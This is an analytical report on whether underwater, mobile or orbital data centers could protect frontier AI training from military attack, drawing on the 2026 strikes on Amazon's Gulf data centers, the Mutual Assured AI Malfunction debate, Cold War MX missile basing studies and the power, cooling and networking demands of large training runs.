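# Underwater, mobile and orbital data centers as protection against attack

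## Why AI data centers could be attacked

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, that houses specialized chips and the equipment they need to run, including transformers, backup generators, cooling pumps and chillers, and cables that link the chips to one another and to the outside world. It differs from an ordinary data center, which stores bank records or serves websites, mostly in how much power it needs. One complex planned for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would have a capacity of five gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. That is about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

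The chips are used for training and inference. Training makes a model by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, such as questions to a chatbot. Frontier-scale training, which produces the strongest current models, now needs power on the order of hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts.

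Inference consists of many small, separate jobs, so an operator that loses one site in an attack can send requests to another if it has spare chips. A training run is one long job that thousands of chips share. An attack that stops those chips stops the run, at least until the developer can resume it elsewhere from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

In a war, an enemy might strike a data center because the other side's armed forces use it. Iran made such a strike in March 2026. Some strategists also worry that a state might strike a data center before any war, to stop a rival from training a model that would make the rival unbeatable.

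### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states (Reuters, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). From 1 March its drones struck two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to businesses and governments. Another drone came down near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

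Amazon had built its network to cope with accidents. It groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones", which are separate sites within 100 kilometers of one another (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If a fire or power cut disables one zone, the others take over.

In its public log of the outage, AWS (2026) at first reported only a "localized power issue" on the afternoon of 1 March, UAE time. About five hours later it added that objects had struck the data center and set it on fire, and that the fire department had shut off the power, including the generators, while it fought the fire. Two zones were still working, and customers who had spread their systems across zones had few problems. About seventeen hours after the first hit, a second zone lost power. Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone but not two, so it began to fail. For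 a time nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region.

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the two losses as simultaneous. They were most of a day apart, according to the log, but the gap did not help customers whose recovery plans allowed for losing only one zone.

Around 60 of Amazon's services were down in the region in the first days, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and several of the UAE's largest banks reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The physical damage had only local effects, as Chan points out, whereas past software faults at Amazon have caused worldwide outages.

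Amazon first expected recovery within hours, then in "at least a day", and by the evening of 2 March it was warning of a prolonged recovery, with structural damage, broken power systems and water damage from the firefighting. On 30 April it still listed 37 UAE services as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, as Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported. In mid-September Amazon said it could not recover the data and resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports the same of one of the three UAE zones. Amazon was replacing the equipment and promised another update "in the coming months". Its log still listed the UAE disruption as open in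 mid-November.

Iran hit the sites several times during the war, so the first drones account for only part of the long outage. Tom's Hardware reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain facility months later, after which Iranian state media declared it "destroyed". The outage therefore shows the effect of repeated attacks, during a war that discouraged repair, more than the effect of a single strike.

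The semi-official Fars News Agency wrote that Iran had targeted Amazon's Bahrain site to find out what part such centers played in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard likewise said that Amazon hosted US military work there. Amazon declined to comment. The claim has some general basis, since the US military uses Amazon's cloud, and several news organizations reported that it used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for intelligence work during the war. It is unknown whether the strikes interrupted any military computing. One Air Force contractor told reporters that the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States.

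Kahn calls these the first air strikes believed to have deliberately targeted data centers. They are good evidence that data centers are exposed. Fences, guards and cameras protect against burglars but not drones, and much of the cooling and power equipment is outdoors, so an attack can shut down a site without damaging its server halls. The Bahrain facility failed without a direct hit. Iran did this with weapons far less capable than a great power's best.

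The attacks on Amazon's data centers are weaker evidence about AI. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anybody was training a frontier model at these sites, and Iran's stated grievance was against the US military. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by restoring backups in other regions, and a developer with a checkpoint stored far away could in principle resume training the same way. But it would need another site of the same size with idle chips, which is much harder to find than room for a bank's database.

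### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case that states would attack data centers to stop an AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues focus on one route to superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of an AI that could do world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed, a decade of development would fit into a year even if progress became only ten times faster. They call this an "intelligence recursion". A state that controlled the process might gain weapons that its rivals could not counter, perhaps including the means to neutralize their nuclear forces, and a state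 that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would see their survival at stake in either case and would sabotage the project or threaten to, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter states from attempting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. As a precedent, they cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

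Sabotage could take many forms, and they arrange these as a ladder of escalation:

1. Espionage against a developer's staff, communications and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing the model's weights or quietly spoiling a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical ones such as missile strikes, on the same targets.
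5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states would rarely need the upper rungs of the escalation ladder. Their model for the lower rungs is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. But if a state shuts out spies and hackers, its rivals could still use missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues claim that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles.

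The main objections to protecting AI data centers by building them underground are time and money. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, adding several years in a race where months matter. Total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be harder than cooling the smaller installations engineers have put there before, and if the next model needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the cavern would be close to impossible. A finished bunker would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Rivals could also sabotage it during the long construction, or deter the project by threatening something else its owner values.

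The engineering objections are plausible, but the figures are given without a supporting calculation and apply to a builder in a hurry. A state that started early, or expected a long contest, might accept the delay. In September 2026 the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware, so at least one country close to recent fighting has taken an interest in the idea.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach understandings against fortifying data centers. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses, on the theory that each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. They also advise building data centers in remote places so that an attack would spare cities. By their reasoning, a state that put its computing safely out of reach would provoke its rivals, who might act before the project was complete.

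### The critics and the reply

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter AI projects the way nuclear weapons deter attack. They argue that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who did it, and the retaliation is almost sure to get through. AI progress is gradual, with no single step that clearly justifies war. A rival may not detect a project that is hidden underground or spread over many sites, and may misjudge what it does see. A strike also might not end the project, since the owner can rebuild or move the training to another facility.

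A Chinese threat to strike American data centers may not be credible, because China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data center would presumably be worse. Wildeford and Delaney also describe the opposite policy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, keep rivals uncertain about them, and promise massive retaliation for an attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

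Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue in a paper for the research organization RAND that a state threatened with sabotage has little reason to give up its AI program. It would lose about as much by giving up as by carrying on and being sabotaged.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer both sets of critics. They write that MAIM is a threat of preemption, so it needs neither a surviving retaliatory force nor a known culprit. Their red line is the intelligence recursion, which would take months or years according to most projections, long enough for rivals to act. They add that deterrence often works without exact red lines, as it has with attacks on the US power grid. They concede the RAND paper's point that a determined state might race anyway. Even then, they argue, threats would push it toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend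 on protection, and it would reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning and fortified its project.

The point about preemption is a good answer to much of the comparison with nuclear retaliation, but a weaker answer to the objection that a strike might fail. Preemption needs no second strike, but the first one has to work. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the current state of engineering to argue that it would. They say the best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take time a developer cannot spare.

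Burial is the only physical refuge Hendrycks and colleagues consider when they discuss how a state might protect its data centers from sabotage. They do not consider the seabed, ships or orbit. Some of their objections to burial would also apply in those places, since insiders and hackers could still reach the computers and a rival could still threaten something else. Their other objections are specific to digging: excavation takes years, heat gets trapped and there is no room to grow. They do not address whether cold seawater, a moving ship or a satellite in constant sunlight would do better on these points, or whether data centers in any of these places would be harder to hit.

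## What makes a data center hard to strike

Strike resistance is the chance that a data center keeps computing, or can soon resume, despite a deliberate attack. It depends on what work the computers must do, what attack they face and how long the owner can wait for them to come back. A site might have an excellent chance against one drone if its owner can tolerate a month's outage, but almost none against a great power's missiles if the work must resume the next day.

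Suppose an attack has a chance A of disabling the site, and the owner then has a chance R of resuming the work in time, there or somewhere else. Strike resistance is

1 − A × (1 − R)

Putting a data center on the seabed, on a ship or in orbit is meant to reduce A, but it may also reduce R, because repair crews would have trouble getting there. For example, a site on land with an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 would have a strike resistance of 60 percent. A site at sea with an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.1 would have a strike resistance of only 55 percent, even though it is much harder to disable.

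### The targeting chain

To put a data center out of action, an attacker has to:

1. find it, by noticing that something is there;
2. identify it as the data center that matters, and not a decoy, a warehouse or an ordinary cloud site;
3. locate it at the moment of impact, which for a moving target means knowing where it will be when the weapon arrives;
4. reach it with a weapon, across whatever distance and through whatever defenses lie in between;
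5. destroy it, or damage it enough to stop the work;
6. confirm the damage.

These steps make up the targeting chain. An attempt fails if any of the first five steps fails, so its chance of success, p, is the product of their chances:

p = find × identify × locate × reach × destroy

Each factor is the chance of completing that step once the earlier ones have succeeded. Confirmation is not in the formula because it does no damage, but an attacker who cannot see the result may waste weapons on a destroyed site or leave a working one alone.

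As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rival wants to strike a ship that carries AI chips. The rival has a 90 percent chance of finding the ship, a 90 percent chance of telling it apart from other ships, a 50 percent chance of still knowing where it is when the weapon arrives, a 70 percent chance of getting past its defenses and an 80 percent chance that a hit disables it. The probability that the attempt succeeds, p, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.23. Each step has at least a 50 percent chance of success, but the whole attempt fails about three times in four. For a campus on land with a publicly known address, the first three factors are close to 1, so p is about 0.56 if the other two stay the same.

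An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the target survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The ship has a 77 percent chance of surviving one attempt, 28 percent of surviving five and 8 percent of surviving ten. The campus has a 2 percent chance of surviving five.

In practice the attempts depend on one another. A rival that has found and identified the ship may not need to do so again, and having more weapons doesn't help if it never finds the ship. If the first two steps succeed or fail only once, with the result applying to every attempt, the ship's chance of surviving ten attempts is 22 percent instead of 8. It never drops below 19 percent, the chance that the rival fails to find or identify the ship, however many attempts the rival makes. Good concealment therefore protects a target against any number of weapons, while defenses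 and thick walls only force the attacker to use more of them.

But searches can also go on for a long time, and the same formula applies to them. A hiding place with a 2 percent chance of being discovered each day has only a 16 percent chance of staying hidden for three months.

### Remoteness, movement and other kinds of protection

Remoteness, mobility and concealment affect different steps of the chain, though people who propose unusual sites for data centers often treat them as much the same thing.

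| Property | What it makes harder | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remoteness | Reaching the target | Defenders and repair crews are far away too |
| Mobility | Locating the target at the moment of impact | A pursuer can follow it |
| Concealment | Finding and identifying the target | Power use, heat and communications can give it away |
| Dispersal, or splitting the target into many parts | Destroying enough of it | The parts may work together poorly |
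| Hardening, or making it able to withstand a hit | Destroying what the weapon reaches | Weapons become more accurate or more powerful |
| Political cost | The decision to attack, and to attack again | The two states are already at war |

A data center on the seabed would be out of reach of the drones that hit Amazon's buildings, and cameras could not easily see it. But it would not move, so a rival would only need to find it once. A ship can move, but it is in plain view. A satellite moves much faster than any ship, but an observer can calculate its path in advance, so speed alone does little to make it harder to hit.

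The political consequences an attacker expects affect whether it starts and how many attempts it makes, which is the n in the formula, but they are not part of the chain. Some measures improve one property and weaken another. Building far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would spare lives but also make an attack easier to order.

### What the attacker wants to achieve

If an attacker only wants to stop one training run, the "destroy" step is easy, because cutting off the power or cooling is enough. But stopping the run achieves little by itself. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors stopping frontier AI development, points out that the developer can resume from its last good checkpoint. A developer that saves a checkpoint every few hours loses a few hours of work, plus the time it takes to get the same number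 of chips running again. After a physical attack, getting the chips running is likely to take far longer than redoing the lost work, and how long it takes depends on spare chips and repairs.

Destroying a data center's chips is harder than damaging the equipment outside, because the attacker has to damage the halls that house them. Cyberattacks may be a poor way to destroy chips. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips sit in many buildings under different operators, who could also save them by switching off the power.

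The most ambitious aim is to delay a whole national program. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample, but a computer model from 2026 supports the same conclusion.

The model starts with a forecast of how much computing power the United States and China will have, and how they will spread it among data centers. It also accounts for better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable AI with fewer chips. Researchers find these algorithms faster when they have more chips for experiments. The model then estimates the date by which each country could train an AI of a chosen level, up to superintelligence. A simulated strike removes some of the chips, and the delay is the gap between the old date and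 the new one.

In simulations, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's computing power in a single round of strikes delays superintelligence very little. Each year's new chips add more computing power than the last year's, so the losses soon stop mattering. Attacking the few factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it happens early. By the time there is strong evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, the rival already has most of the chips it needs. Attacking data centers and factories together stays effective for longer, and the longest delays come from continuing to destroy 90 percent of new computing power each month. Even so, no simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

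An attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, counting factories, some of which would need several separate hits. If each of 40 targets received one attempt with the 0.56 chance of success from the example above, about 18 would survive. China would find this especially hard, since it would have more targets to destroy and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home.

In one version of the model, the government under attack responds by giving nine-tenths of its surviving computing power to its leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This almost cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the company could end up with more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

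These results depend on some assumptions that favor the defender, so real delays could be longer. The model assumes that the defender keeps building data centers on its original schedule, although investors and insurers might not want to pay for buildings that a rival has just bombed. It also assumes that algorithms improve very quickly near the end, as AI does more of the research. It uses national totals, but chips left over at a dozen damaged sites may not be able to share one large training run. The model covers only attacks on chips and the factories that make them, so other kinds of sabotage might work better.

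If the model is roughly right, a government that wants its AI program to survive a war has little need for submerged or orbiting data centers, because it can build many ordinary ones and replace those it loses. Protecting a single site matters more to a government that fears a few strikes at a decisive moment, such as when a very large training run is about to finish. A delay of some months could then make it lose the AI race, if the race is as close as Hendrycks and colleagues believe.

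### The search for a missile base that could survive

The United States faced a similar problem around 1980 with its nuclear missiles. About 1,000 intercontinental ballistic missiles stood in concrete silos whose locations the Soviet Union knew, and Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy them. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) rated 30 ways of basing a new missile, the MX, against 11 criteria, including cost, public safety, endurance after an attack and survival against whatever weapons the Soviets might build in response.

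Many of the options resemble today's proposals for data centers:

- Ships: about 65, with 40 at sea at any time, would roam the oceans with eight missiles each. The Department of Defense objected that satellites and trailing vessels could always find them, and that escorting them with warships would cost too much.
- Barges: about 1,400 would move along 29,000 miles of rivers and coastal waterways. A modest increase in Soviet missiles would be enough to cover the whole length.
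- The seabed: missiles would lie in capsules off the coast until a sonar signal released them. This was cheap, and the missiles could last for months. But sonar could find them, and nobody could check that they still worked without risking giving away their position.
- Orbit: on warning of an attack, rockets would carry the warheads into space, where they could wait for about 15 days on battery power. The Soviets could attack them there, and a false alarm would leave the United States with nuclear weapons in orbit that it had no proven way to recover.
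- Trains: these would travel on ordinary railways, where the crews and dispatchers would know where they were, and so, probably, would spies.
- Aircraft: these could stay in the air for only a few hours at a time, and they would need airfields that the Soviets could bomb.

Treaties also banned nuclear weapons on the seabed and in orbit.

Deep tunnels had the best endurance of all the missile-basing options, according to the Department of Defense. But an attacker could seal the exits or destroy the antennas, leaving missiles that were intact but couldn't be launched. A well-protected data center might likewise survive an attack but be unusable if it lost its power supply or data cables.

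The Department of Defense preferred to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters. Trucks would occasionally move the missiles, or pretend to, and the empty shelters would hold decoys. The Soviets would have to destroy all 4,600 shelters to be sure of destroying the missiles. The shelters had to be strong as well as numerous, because one explosion might otherwise destroy several. By the department's figures, a one-megaton bomb destroys targets across 441 square miles if they can withstand only 1 pound per square inch of blast pressure, but across 0.3 square miles if they can withstand 1,000. The shelters would withstand 600 pounds per square inch and stand about a mile apart.

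The MX shelter plan would have cost $33.8 billion in 1980 dollars. Congress approved it, but in October 1981 President Reagan dropped the shelters and decided to put at least 100 missiles in strengthened versions of existing silos until a better option was found. *The MX Basing Debate* (Medalia, 1981), a briefing for Congress, reported a consensus that any plan had to be politically acceptable as well as able to survive an attack. It also reported widespread doubt that the stronger silos would do much to help the missiles survive.

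Congress had also asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the question. OTA judged five options feasible in *MX Missile Basing* (1981), though all had serious risks, high costs or other major drawbacks. The report's chapters on the sea are the most useful for data centers because they explain why a ship is so much harder to hide than a submarine.

The chapter *Surface Ship Basing of MX* describes a hypothetical fleet of 30 fast missile ships disguised as merchant vessels, with movable superstructures and false hatches. They would sail over 50 to 60 million square miles of ocean, where 1,500 to 3,000 of the world's 24,000 merchant ships could pass for one of them. The disguise would be least useful in port, because the ships would have to load their missiles at special docks that satellites and spies could watch. Soviet vessels could also wait outside the harbor and follow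 them out, which would remove the need to find, identify and locate them at sea.

To escape, a ship would need bad weather. Visibility at sea falls below a mile on about 5 percent of days. If a ship had a 50 percent chance of losing its pursuer on such a day, about 80 percent of the fleet would be under pursuit at any time. With a 25 percent chance, 90 percent of the fleet would be. Under much more generous assumptions, that ships could seek out bad weather and always escaped in it, 7 percent would be under pursuit. OTA concluded that the number of ships likely to survive would change so much and so unpredictably that nobody could say how many to build.

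In *Small Submarine Basing of MX*, OTA was much more optimistic. It considered a fleet of 51 small submarines, with 28 always at sea, and expected that the Soviets would be unable to target them. The Department of Defense had rejected a similar idea, partly because submarines kept close to the American coast would each have only about 15,000 square miles to hide in, compared with a million for a large Trident submarine. Both studies agreed that large Trident-type submarines were safe because the Soviets could not find them. Speed contributed little to this protection, since the small submarines would have traveled more slowly than the ships.

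Survival also depended on how many weapons the Soviets built. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that close to half of a planned force of 500 small mobile missiles would survive an attack if they kept to arms control limits, but fewer than 15 percent if they expanded their forces. The cheapest way to help more missiles survive was to spread them over a larger area.

### Missiles and training runs

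A missile only has to survive until it is launched, while a training site has to keep working for months. A missile on the seabed can also lie silent, but a data center constantly uses power, gives off heat and exchanges data with the outside world, so a rival has more to detect and more time to detect it. Even a small daily chance of detection adds up over that time. OTA calculated, for example, that a 5 percent chance of bad weather on any one day becomes a 95 percent chance of at least one such day during a 60-day patrol. In that case the accumulated chance helps a ship escape a pursuer, but with a data center it helps the rival searching for it.

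An attack on a missile force must destroy most of it at nearly the same time, or the other side will retaliate with what survives. A missile ship that the enemy finds one week and loses track of the next is therefore unharmed unless war starts in between. By contrast, a state that wants to stop a training run could strike the data center the day it finds it.

Missile forces can also tolerate losses. OTA assumed 200 missiles at sea so that 100 would be left after an attack. Losses disrupt AI training more, because all the chips work on the same job. If a developer spread a training run over ten ships, sinking one could interrupt the other nine until engineers had reorganized the work.

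In other ways, the comparison with missiles makes data centers look worse off than they are. A developer that loses a site keeps most of its progress if it has a checkpoint stored safely elsewhere. Several of the objections to putting missiles at sea, on the seabed or in orbit don't apply to computers, because they were about accuracy, the danger of moving nuclear weapons past towns, or treaties that ban such weapons there.

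The Cold War studies also assumed an attack with thousands of nuclear warheads. An attacker that does not know exactly where a target is can cover the whole area with nuclear explosions. A state that wanted to stop an AI project without starting a nuclear war would presumably use conventional weapons, which have to land on the target or very close to it. Location uncertainty, the size of the area where a target could be when the weapon arrives, therefore protects a data center from conventional weapons better than it protected a missile from nuclear ones.

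OTA also reported a political disagreement over where to base missiles. Some people wanted to keep them on American soil because an enemy would hesitate more to attack the United States itself than to attack something at sea. Others thought that moving them offshore would make war less likely, since the Soviets would have nothing to gain by striking first at a force they could not find. The first argument applies directly to data centers. The second holds only if the site at sea is almost impossible to target, which OTA believed of submarines but not of ships.

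## What frontier training demands of a site

A frontier AI data center is much harder to move than the MX missile, which was small enough to go by truck. The largest one in operation in November 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The data center figures come from *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and says that about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

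A data center can run many jobs at once, so its capacity is a poor guide to the power any one training run uses. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* put the largest known run at just over 100 megawatts in August 2026. Companies publish little about their newest models, so the true figure is probably higher. Epoch AI found that the power of the largest runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, starting from 100 megawatts in 2025, a single run would need a gigawatt by about 2028. Epoch AI's own forecast for 2030 is 4 to 16 gigawatts.

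A data center on the seabed or in orbit would take years to design and build, so the fair test is whether it could host the runs of the year it opened. A reasonable yardstick is one gigawatt, in one place or in several places with very fast links between them, for the three months or more that a run now lasts. A gigawatt is enough for about 370,000 chips in 5,100 racks, by the figures for a recent Nvidia system in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

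### Power and heat

Training chips work in near lockstep, computing and then pausing together to exchange results. During a pause, the power draw of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the swings across the whole data center reached tens of megawatts when the company trained Llama 3. The utility Dominion found a load on its grid that rose and fell about every 2.5 seconds, which at first looked like a fault in the grid's stability but came from AI training, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

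*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that generators have to match demand continuously, but the automatic controls that adjust them work over minutes. Operators therefore smooth out swings in power demand at the data center. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), on the company's AI site near Atlanta, lists three methods: giving the chips extra work during lulls, having the chips limit their own power, and storing energy on site. All three could work at sea or in orbit, but a site with its own power plant would depend on them more because it would have no other customers whose demand could dilute the swings.

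The power also has to stay on throughout training. The Atlanta site's grid connection is so reliable that Microsoft left out backup generators and batteries for the AI chips. This saves money, but anyone who cuts the connection stops the training. A site away from the grid would have to generate all its own power, and in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation.

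Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat. Each rack at the Atlanta site uses about 140 kilowatts, as much as 90 household space heaters. Air cannot easily carry away that much heat, so Microsoft pumps liquid through metal plates on the chips and sends the heat to a large chiller plant outside. Removing a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 24 tonnes of water a second. Cooling equipment and losses in the power system add to the electricity demand, and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a gigawatt of computers requires 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts at peak. Even ordinary midday heat slowed Meta's chips by 1 to 2 percent.

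### Why the chips must be close together

In each training step, the chips process a large batch of text and compute the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each of the model's weights to reduce its errors. To process the batch quickly, the developer gives copies of the model to many groups of chips, and each group takes a different share of the text. Each group computes a different gradient, so the groups have to average their gradients and make the same changes to every copy before the next step, or the copies would become different models. A slow or broken group therefore holds up all the others.

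Chips within a group have to work together even more closely. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the developer splits its layers, and even single calculations, among many chips that exchange results throughout each step. In Microsoft's racks, the links between chips carry 1.8 terabytes a second, about 18 times as much as a chip can send to another rack. The Atlanta building has two stories because stacking the racks shortens the cables. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's network, a message to another rack nearby takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model in one building and sends only gradients between buildings.

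A cluster's bisection bandwidth measures how tightly its chips can work together. It is the total data rate of the links between two halves of the cluster, split at the point where that total is lowest. If the bandwidth is low, the cluster behaves more like two smaller ones.

Epoch AI's analysis of a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, shows how much the links between sites matter. The model has 72 trillion weights, far more than any known model, and each training step takes about five seconds of computing. At 16 bits per weight, each link has to carry about 1.15 million gigabits per step. The smallest site uses 300 megawatts and has about 1,530 racks, each able to send 28.8 terabits a second. If its network had no bottlenecks, half of the racks could send the other half about 22,000 terabits a second.

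| Link | Terabits per second | Time to carry one step's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Between two halves of the 300-megawatt site | 22,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| Dedicated fiber between sites, as in the plan | 6,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| All of MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 | 6 seconds |
| A 10-gigabit office internet line | 0.01 | 32 hours |

Real clusters have bottlenecks, such as the links between zones of a building in Meta's network, which can carry only 1/2.8 of what the chips could send. That would cut the 22,000 to about 8,000, not much more than the fiber. The exchanges would add at most 5 percent to a 100-day run over the planned fiber. With the transatlantic cable's full capacity, the chips would spend more time waiting than computing, and with the office line, the 1.8 million steps would take more than 6,000 years.

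Distance is a minor problem, since light crosses the 4,800 kilometers of fiber in 24 milliseconds. Distant sites do need an enormous data rate, which a developer on land can buy. Epoch AI put the cost of the fiber and switches at $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. GeekWire reported that Microsoft has already joined its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away, so that both can work on a single job. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one big campus where they can get the power, because each extra site and cable adds permits, complexity and another possible point of failure.

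Splitting a training run this way does little to protect it from attack, because losing one site or its fiber interrupts the others. The same would be true of a run spread over several ships. Fiber could connect a seabed data center or a moored barge, but not a moving ship, and links between satellites carry far less data than fiber.

### Breakdowns and repairs

If a cluster has 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, the first is expected to fail in less than half an hour, according to *MCCL* (2026). Five years divided by 100,000 is about 26 minutes.

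In 2024, Meta published a detailed record of training the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Unexpected problems interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the interruptions, and software bugs caused about 13 percent. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

Salpekar and colleagues report newer figures from a Meta job on about 32,000 chips, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The 2024 job had about 3.8, assuming eight chips to a server, so the equipment had become more reliable. But clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. At the newer rate, a gigawatt site with 370,000 chips would have about 100 interruptions a day.

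With 100,000 chips, Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as the rate on 32,000 chips would suggest. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44 percent. They therefore let the healthy copies of the model continue while the copy with the broken chip restarts. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

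Some breakdowns need a technician and others only a restart, but estimates of the split vary widely. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but 73 percent of those in a study of 256 chips. Software can also move a job onto spare machines, which is why Meta's staff had to intervene by hand only three times in the 54 days. But somebody still has to fix or replace the broken machines, or the spares run out.

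Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates the cost of running an orbital data center without repairs. In its model, the data center loses about 9 percent of its computing power a year, leaving 62 percent after five years. To make up for this, the owner would have to buy about 40 percent more launches, solar panels and other supporting hardware. The estimate includes damage from radiation, so sealed servers underwater might last longer, as Microsoft hoped when it sank some. In orbit or underwater, an owner who cannot send in technicians has to pay for spares in advance.

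### Replacing the chips

Leading AI chips do about 40 percent more computing per watt each year, according to Epoch AI. After five years, new chips do more than five times as much with the same electricity. A hidden site with a fixed power supply would therefore fall behind even if nothing in it broke. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, also according to Epoch AI, partly because chips have improved and partly because sites have grown.

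On land, the owner of a data center can replace the chips and keep the rest. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and everything else besides computing hardware. To replace the chips, an owner who can't open a satellite or sealed capsule has to replace much of the other equipment too. Forethought assumes that a whole orbital data center would last five years.

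Refitting a gigawatt site means replacing thousands of racks. This would make the site harder to hide, because a rival that had not yet found it could watch for the deliveries.

### Training with less communication

Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train a model at distant sites without exchanging gradients at every step. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own full copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies, use the result to update a shared version, and continue training from it. The method loses only a little quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the data sent by a factor of 500. Developers can cut it further by rounding the numbers or sending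 only the most important ones.

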